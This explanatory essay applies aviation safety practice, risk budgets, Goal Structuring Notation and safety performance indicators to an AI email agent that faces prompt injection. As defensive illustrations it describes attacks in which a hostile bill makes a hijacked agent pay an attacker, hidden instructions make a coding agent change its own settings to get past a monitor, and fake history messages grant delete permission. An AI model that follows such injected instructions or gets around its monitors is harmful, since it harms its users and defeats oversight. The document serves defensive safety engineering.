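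Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness would only reduce the rate from 3.5 per cent to about 3.0 per cent. If all three were independent, the rate would be 0.1 per cent. The company would do better to find out what the 3 per cent have in common, or to add a different type of safeguard, such as a spending limit enforced outside the model.

Testing each safeguard separately cannot reveal this problem, because each one misses 10 per cent of attacks in both cases. The company has to run the same attacks against both safeguards and count how often both fail.

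The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Since a single failure must not cause a catastrophe, two backups that share a power supply or a design error may count as one. An AI developer could apply the same rule to two monitors built on the same model. The rule is strict, but without it a developer could claim to meet almost any target by adding safeguards and multiplying their failure probabilities together.

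A safeguard may also have stopped working without anyone noticing. According to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the earlier rules let the agency certify an aircraft in which a hidden failure could combine with another failure to cause a catastrophe. The new rule limits how likely such hidden failures may be.

In the FAA's worked example, a design does not pass even though its two failures have a combined probability of one in a billion. One of the failures is hidden and has a probability of 4 in 1,000, which exceeds the limit of 1 in 1,000. While that failure is present, the aircraft is only one more failure away from catastrophe. An AI company could guard against a similar hidden failure by sending harmless test attacks through its filter every hour, so that a broken filter would not go unnoticed for a month.

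### When an average hides the catastrophe

The agent's budget counts every serious harm equally. That is reasonable if the harms are similar in size, but misleading if one could be a million times worse than another.

Suppose that 999 incidents in 1,000 cost £10,000 each and the other costs £1 billion. The average is about £1 million, although almost every incident costs a hundredth of that. A company that has seen 100 incidents has about a 90 per cent chance of never having seen a £1 billion incident. In that case it would estimate the average at £10,000, which is 100 times too low, and could not tell from its records that the estimate was wrong.

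Statisticians call losses heavy-tailed when very large ones are rare but not rare enough to ignore. If losses ten times as large happen a tenth as often, losses between £1,000 and £10,000 add as much to the average as losses between £100 million and £1 billion. The average then depends on how large a loss is assumed to be possible, and a company cannot determine that from its past incidents.

Aviation deals with this partly by setting separate limits for different severities, so a manufacturer cannot offset a high chance of catastrophe with a low chance of minor faults. The size of an airliner also helps, because it limits how many people on board can die in one accident. The FAA's most severe category covers both two deaths and several hundred. For AI, a category ranging from two deaths to human extinction would be far too broad, so a budget needs several limits, with much lower probabilities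 for the largest losses.

A developer can also limit the size of the loss directly, as with the daily spending cap described earlier. This doesn't work for information, because once a model has told someone how to make a weapon, the developer can't control how many people that person harms.

If a failure matters only during landing, the FAA also requires the manufacturer to assess the risk during landing, rather than average it over hours of cruising. An AI company should similarly assess its risk on days when its agent is under concentrated attack, as well as the yearly average.

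### Numbers for AI risk

Attempts to calculate the risk from advanced AI are at an early stage. Touzet and colleagues report that most published scenarios cover one field, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and do not usually trace the whole path from a model's abilities to the harm. Researchers who do assign probabilities tend to overlook how the steps depend on one another.

One of the more complete estimates comes from a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for the yearly chance of a human-caused pandemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.5 per cent if AI models could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell back to about 0.4 per cent if governments and companies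 also adopted certain safeguards.

These figures are useful as estimates of the risk of doing nothing about safeguards, but they are opinions about an event with hardly any precedents. Other estimates, including Greenblatt's for scheming, also depend heavily on judgement.

The largest uncertainties are more about people than models, because capability tests don't measure how many attackers there are or what they would do. Touzet and colleagues call for research that links laboratory tests to real-world harm. Until that research is available, they suggest getting estimates from a varied group of experts who have been trained to judge their own uncertainty, and revising those estimates as evidence arrives.

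They also recommend giving each step a range of values and calculating the result thousands of times, drawing values at random from those ranges. In the agent example, the company knows how many sessions it handles. Suppose it is 90 per cent confident that each of the other three numbers is at most three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the external harm has a 90 per cent range of about 0.07 to 3.4 a year.

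The average of that range is about 0.98, nearly twice the company's original figure of 0.5. It is higher because tripling 0.5 adds 1.0, while dividing it by three removes only 0.33. A company that multiplies its best guesses will therefore tend to underestimate the expected harm, and the more uncertain the guesses are, the larger the underestimate.

The range helps the company decide what to do next, although Touzet and colleagues accept that people tend to trust precise-looking numbers too much. The company could largely settle one of the three uncertain numbers by counting hostile content in its logs. If its original guess proved right, the range would narrow to about 0.11 to 2.4. Restricting the agent's permissions would then lower the whole range fivefold, to about 0.02 to 0.47. The top of the range would still be above the limit of 0.3, even without counting internal faults, so a cautious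 company would strengthen its defences further before launching the agent at full scale.

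## How is a safety case written around a hazard that stays?

A company that runs an AI agent on its incoming email cannot stop strangers from sending hostile messages. If its safety case claimed that no attack would succeed, one hijacked session would prove the claim false. The company can instead argue that some attacks will succeed but the harm will stay within a stated limit while attacks continue.

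The example here is the agent from the risk budget, with its permissions restricted. About 1,000 hostile emails reach it each year, and together they cause an average of 0.1 serious harms a year. If the company allots half of its total limit of 0.3 to attacks, the safety case has to show that attacks cause an average of no more than 0.15 serious harms a year.

Serious harms are too rare for a company to check the main claim in a safety case by counting them, so it has to divide the claim into parts it can measure sooner.

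### The argument in Goal Structuring Notation

Many engineers draw their safety arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case that used GSN. Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) publishes the rules in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021).

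Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) calls a claim a goal and draws it as a rectangle. A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, explains how lower goals support a higher one. A solution, drawn as a circle, refers to evidence. Context defines the terms and scope, and an assumption is a statement the writers deliberately leave unproved. Solid-headed arrows lead from a goal to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows lead to context and assumptions. A hollow diamond marks an undeveloped goal, which the writers have not yet argued for.

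As a nested list instead of a diagram, the email agent's safety case looks like this:

- Top goal: while hostile emails keep arriving, they cause at most 0.15 serious harms a year on average.
  - Context: the agent's model, tools and permissions in December 2026, and the company's definition of serious harm.
  - Strategy: follow a hostile email from arrival to harm, then consider what happens outside the assumed conditions.
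    - Assumption: emails that are better at hijacking the agent are no better at causing damage afterwards.
    - Arrival goal: at most 1,500 hostile emails a year reach the agent.
      - Assumption: attackers gain no new reason to target the company.
      - Solution: mail logs, and checks on what the filter misses.
    - Hijacking goal: the agent acts on at most one in 100 of these emails.
      - Assumption: real attackers are no more skilled or persistent than the testers.
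      - Solution: results of attacks that outside testers wrote.
    - Damage goal: at most one in 100 of those actions does serious harm.
      - Assumption: the agent can act only through tools that the company controls.
      - Solution: tests in which the agent tries to carry out harmful instructions.
    - Recovery goal: within an hour of a successful attack, staff stop it from working again.
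      - Assumption: successful attacks leave traces in the logs.
      - Solution: timed drills.
    - Overload goal: if hostile emails exceed the assumed rate, the agent stops acting without human approval.
      - Assumption: enough staff are available to take over.
      - Solution: drills with a flood of harmless test attacks.
    - Undeveloped goal: the limit also holds if an attacker writes from an employee's own account.

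The limits on arrival, hijacking and damage multiply to give the limit in the top goal (1,500 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 0.15). SCSC points out that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. A reviewer still has to judge how good each piece of evidence is and what would overturn it.

### What would support or defeat each claim

The mail filter's logs count only the hostile emails that the filter recognises, so a falling count could mean that fewer are arriving or that the filter is missing a new kind. Reading emails at random is a slow way to find out, because if one in 10,000 is hostile, staff would have to read about 30,000 to find three. They would learn more by reviewing the sessions in which the agent tried to do something that its permissions blocked.

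A large campaign that the filter missed would defeat the arrival claim. A new feature that made the agent worth attacking, such as the power to issue refunds, might also defeat it.

The company claims a hijacking rate of one in 100, not zero, because current defences only reduce the risk of prompt injection. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how agents fail, confirms this. The evidence for the claimed rate should come from attacks that the company did not use to train the agent or the filter.

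Testers can also measure how hard the agent is to attack. In a safety case that AISI sketched for an AI assistant, a developer's testers estimate the effort needed to get around the safeguards, and the developer then uses a model to estimate how far that effort would discourage misuse. The email company could record how many hours its testers need to write an email that hijacks the agent. A claim based on that figure would fail if somebody published such an email, or if the supplier updated the model and the new version was easier to hijack.

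*APEX* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents, observes that a prompt injection affects the outside world only when the agent acts. The company can therefore limit the damage by restricting the agent's actions. It can't block all untrusted input, because the agent has to read customers' emails to answer them.

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) describes a monitor that withdraws some of an agent's tools after the agent reads untrusted content. The monitor restores them when a new session starts or a trusted input arrives. A monitor can also limit how often the agent uses a tool, require the user's approval, or check payments against a list of allowed payees.

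The choice of limit matters. In one test, a bill contains an instruction to pay the attacker as well, and the hijacked agent pays the attacker before the bill. A limit of one payment would have let the attacker's payment through and blocked the genuine one, whereas a list of allowed payees that left out the attacker would have stopped the theft.

The damage claim fails if the agent can change its own limits. In another case from the same work, instructions hidden in a source file made a coding agent in the VS Code editor change a setting and then run a command that the monitor would otherwise have refused. The editor's makers have since made the agent ask the user before it edits such settings. The claim also fails if the agent can act by a route that the monitor does not cover, which *APEX* explicitly excludes from its guarantee.

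**Recovery.** An attacker who finds an email that works every time can send it again. At one copy an hour, the attacker would hijack the agent 720 times in a 30-day month. If one hijacking in 100 does serious harm, that averages 7.2 serious harms. If staff block the email after a day, the average falls to 0.24, still above the limit for a whole year. If they block it within an hour, it falls to about 0.01.

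Some systems can detect an attack and undo its effects. In a test of *SafeHarness* (2026), an attacker added four fake messages to an agent's history, giving the agent blanket permission to delete files. The unprotected agent carried out a destructive deletion. SafeHarness blocked four of the agent's actions, identified the permission as fake and returned the session to its last saved state.

That is a single case, and a company can't recover a sent payment or confidential email in the same way. Holding outgoing payments for an hour would give staff time to cancel them. The recovery claim would fail against an attack that left nothing unusual in the logs, such as one that made the agent include a little private data in otherwise normal replies.

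A suspension can overload the company's staff. While it lasts, the agent can go on sorting mail and drafting replies, but an employee has to approve anything it sends, pays or deletes. The agent handles about 27,000 sessions a day. If one session in 50 needs a two-minute approval, employees will spend about 18 hours a day on approvals. If the company doesn't have enough staff for this, it will be tempted to lift the suspension early.

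An attacker could also deliberately cause a suspension by sending enough hostile email, so the company must be able to operate under one for weeks. A drill would defeat the claim if the agent kept acting or approvals piled up.

The goal about employees' accounts has no evidence yet. Because the writers have marked it as undeveloped, a reviewer can see the gap and decide whether the agent should run before the company closes it.

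### Who should try to defeat the argument

Greenblatt argues in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* that writing a safety case is bad for researchers' judgement because their task is to argue that a model is safe, and that companies will also want the case to make them look good. Greenblatt would prefer a risk report that sets out the strongest arguments for and against there being a serious risk.

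Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development, but that doesn't protect a team working to a launch date. Giving other people the job of defeating the argument is better protection.

GSN has an extension that lets an assessor attach counter-evidence or a counter-argument to any goal, solution or assumption, or to the links between them. A cross marks whatever the challenge defeats. Suppose an assessor finds that emails containing invisible text hijack the agent one time in five, and attaches this result to the hijacking goal. The company then has to show either that such emails are rare enough to keep the overall rate below one in 100, or that it has fixed the problem. SCSC allows unresolved challenges to stay in a finished safety case as doubts the company has accepted, so readers can see them.

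Greenblatt accepts part of this, agreeing that the burden of proof should be on developers. He thinks they should plausibly include a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise. The reviewers would have no financial ties to the company, could ask for more information, and would comment publicly on the level of risk. These conditions matter because an assessor who depends on the company for work has a reason not to press a challenge too hard.

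Writing a safety case can also improve the writers' understanding. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a speaker whose team had worked on safety cases for more than two years describes moving from hypothetical future models to a real one. The team had to establish exactly what security it had in place, which usefully changed its focus "quite dramatically". This is the team's own account, and a team can learn a great deal from writing a safety case and still reach too favourable a conclusion.

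### A safety case that lists eliminated faults

The company could instead have written a safety case that lists the faults it has eliminated. SCSC illustrates GSN with such a strategy, an "argument by appeal to elimination of all hazards", which assumes that the engineers have identified every credible hazard.

For the email agent, the list might include invisible text, fake invoices and instructions hidden in attachments, each with a test showing that the attack no longer works. If attackers invent another method, the agent can pass every test and still be unsafe. The list also leaves out how many attacks to expect and what happens after one succeeds.

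A safety case that limits total harm can also make a company complacent about faults it could easily fix. An engineer might need only an afternoon to set up the removal of invisible text from incoming emails, but if harm is already below 0.15 a year, the goals above don't require this fix. The duty to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable does require it, so the company should also keep a list of known faults and what it has done about each.

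Listing eliminated faults is the right approach when the company can define the fault precisely and show that it is gone. For example, an agent with no way to make payments cannot pay an attacker, so the company doesn't need to estimate how many hostile emails will arrive.

A mathematical proof can sometimes provide a similar assurance for an agent that keeps its tools. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) compares an agent that attackers can hijack with a reference agent. The agent is "relatively secure" if it leaks nothing that the reference agent would not. The theory and its case studies take up about 31,600 lines of computer-checked proof and cover monitors that restrict tools, limit their use or require approval.

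If a company's monitor meets the conditions of such a proof, the company can list the leaks covered by the proof as eliminated. The theory covers only leaks through prompt injection, so it would not rule out a fraudulent payment. The company also has to show that its software behaves like the mathematical model. Within those limits, a proof is better than a test result because it also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

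The email company can use both approaches by putting the faults it has eliminated under the damage goal. For example, if it has removed the agent's ability to delete files, its estimate only has to cover the agent's remaining actions.

### Keeping the safety case true

All the figures in the safety case describe the agent and its attackers at one point in time. UL 4600, the autonomous vehicle standard described earlier, requires companies to keep checking a safety case's claims with safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and if the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out that a claim can also be false when the measurement has not crossed the threshold.

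UL 4600 requires companies to use some indicators that warn of harm before it happens, not only indicators that count past harm. For the email agent, the weekly count of hostile emails can give that warning.

The assumed maximum of 1,500 hostile emails a year is about 115 every four weeks, and the company expects about 77. If the count for any four-week period goes above 115, the company's software suspends the agent's permission to act without approval. If the rate rose from 19 a week to 40, the suspension would happen in the second week. Chance alone would almost never push the count above 115 if the emails arrived independently, but attackers often send them in batches, so the company should expect some false alarms.

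The suspension should be automatic, because a manager with a full inbox has a strong reason to wait another week. It can also be partial, so the email company could first withdraw the agent's most dangerous tools. Ratiu and colleagues describe responses for self-driving cars that range from lowering their speed to keeping them out of certain areas to grounding the whole fleet. AISI proposes something similar for AI assistants, with continuous tests or rewards for people who report jailbreaks. If the estimated risk becomes unacceptable, the developer improves its safeguards or changes how it offers the assistant.

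The indicators can also fail. Ratiu and colleagues suggest a further alarm for any loss that occurs when none of the lower-level indicators has crossed its threshold. One such loss would not disprove the email company's top claim, since a rate of 0.15 a year allows for one serious harm every six or seven years. But it should still prompt the company to look for something it isn't measuring.

Without this kind of checking, a safety case can become paperwork. The safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft, one of which was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, took nearly four years to write and cost more than £400,000. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that it had missed the key dangers. The review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, blames a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

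Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the review, later listed the problems with such documents, including length, obscure language and a lack of input from the people who operate the equipment. The review had recommended renaming them "risk cases", but Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. The new name might have reminded writers to look for danger, but it would not have led more people to read the documents.

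The length of safety cases is still a problem. Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation* reports that those for offshore installations now run to 400 to 800 pages, and that very few of the workers they are meant to protect will ever read one. Nuclear Engineering International's *A catalyst for change* reports that a British review also criticised nuclear safety cases as disproportionately large and complex. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, consider some of the objections to safety cases credible.

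The email company can reduce this danger by keeping the main argument short enough for the people who run the agent to read, and by connecting it to decisions they make. They are unlikely to forget about a safety case if the agent loses permissions when a threshold in it is crossed. But if the company raised the threshold after every alarm, the safety case would soon stop affecting decisions, however well it was maintained.

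### When "irreducible" becomes an excuse

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia shows how engineers can come to treat a fault as a fact of nature. Insulating foam on the shuttle's external fuel tank tended to break off during launch and hit the spacecraft. The foam was part of the shuttle system, and the design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), with each successful landing NASA's engineers and managers increasingly saw the shedding as "inevitable". In January 2003, foam hit Columbia during launch, and the damage destroyed the shuttle on its return, killing all seven astronauts.

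NASA's definition of an "accepted risk" should have prevented this, because it required a threat to be known and understood, impossible to eliminate completely, and unlikely to happen again. But NASA had not established why the foam came off, and one part of the tank, the left bipod ramp, had lost foam on about one in ten of the flights with good enough pictures to tell. Managers still classified the foam loss as an accepted risk, which made it easier to keep flying.

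Whoever calls a hazard irreducible should therefore have to prove it. Similarly, under Section 40 of Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, a defendant prosecuted for failing to do what was reasonably practicable must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. The email company can meet this burden of proof with the irreducibility test described earlier.

The label should cover only sending hostile emails, not the harm they cause, because the company controls the filter, the permissions and the one-hour delay on payments.

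Columbia also shows the danger that spending on recovery will displace the removal of faults. After a large piece of foam came off in 1983, NASA repaired the damage to the shuttle and closed the matter before the next flight. The documents recorded the repairs but no correction of the cause. The repairs only returned the shuttle to its previous condition, and NASA did not significantly improve its ability to survive such impacts in the following years.

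The email company could make the same mistake by restoring the deleted files after each attack and closing the incident. It can guard against this with a hazard log, which safety engineers use to track hazards and assign work on them. Staff could close an incident only after recording what let the attack through and whether it is practicable to remove that weakness. The company would then compare the cost and benefit of removing it with those of faster recovery. Faster recovery will sometimes be the better use of money, especially while nobody knows how to fix the underlying fault.

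Every label needs an expiry date as well as the date of the claim. The claim that the company can't stop strangers from sending hostile emails might last a year, but the claim that the model can't reliably separate instructions from data should expire within six months, or sooner if the supplier releases a new version. To renew either claim, the company would have to look again at the available measures and have an outside assessor check its reasons.

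An expiry date is useful only if missing it has consequences. In October 2002, three months before Columbia's last launch, foam damaged a booster rocket on another shuttle. Managers asked for an explanation of the cause by 5 December, although the next shuttle was due to fly on 10 November. They later moved the deadline to after Columbia's planned return. If the email company lets a label expire, the agent should automatically lose the permissions that depended on it until somebody does the review.
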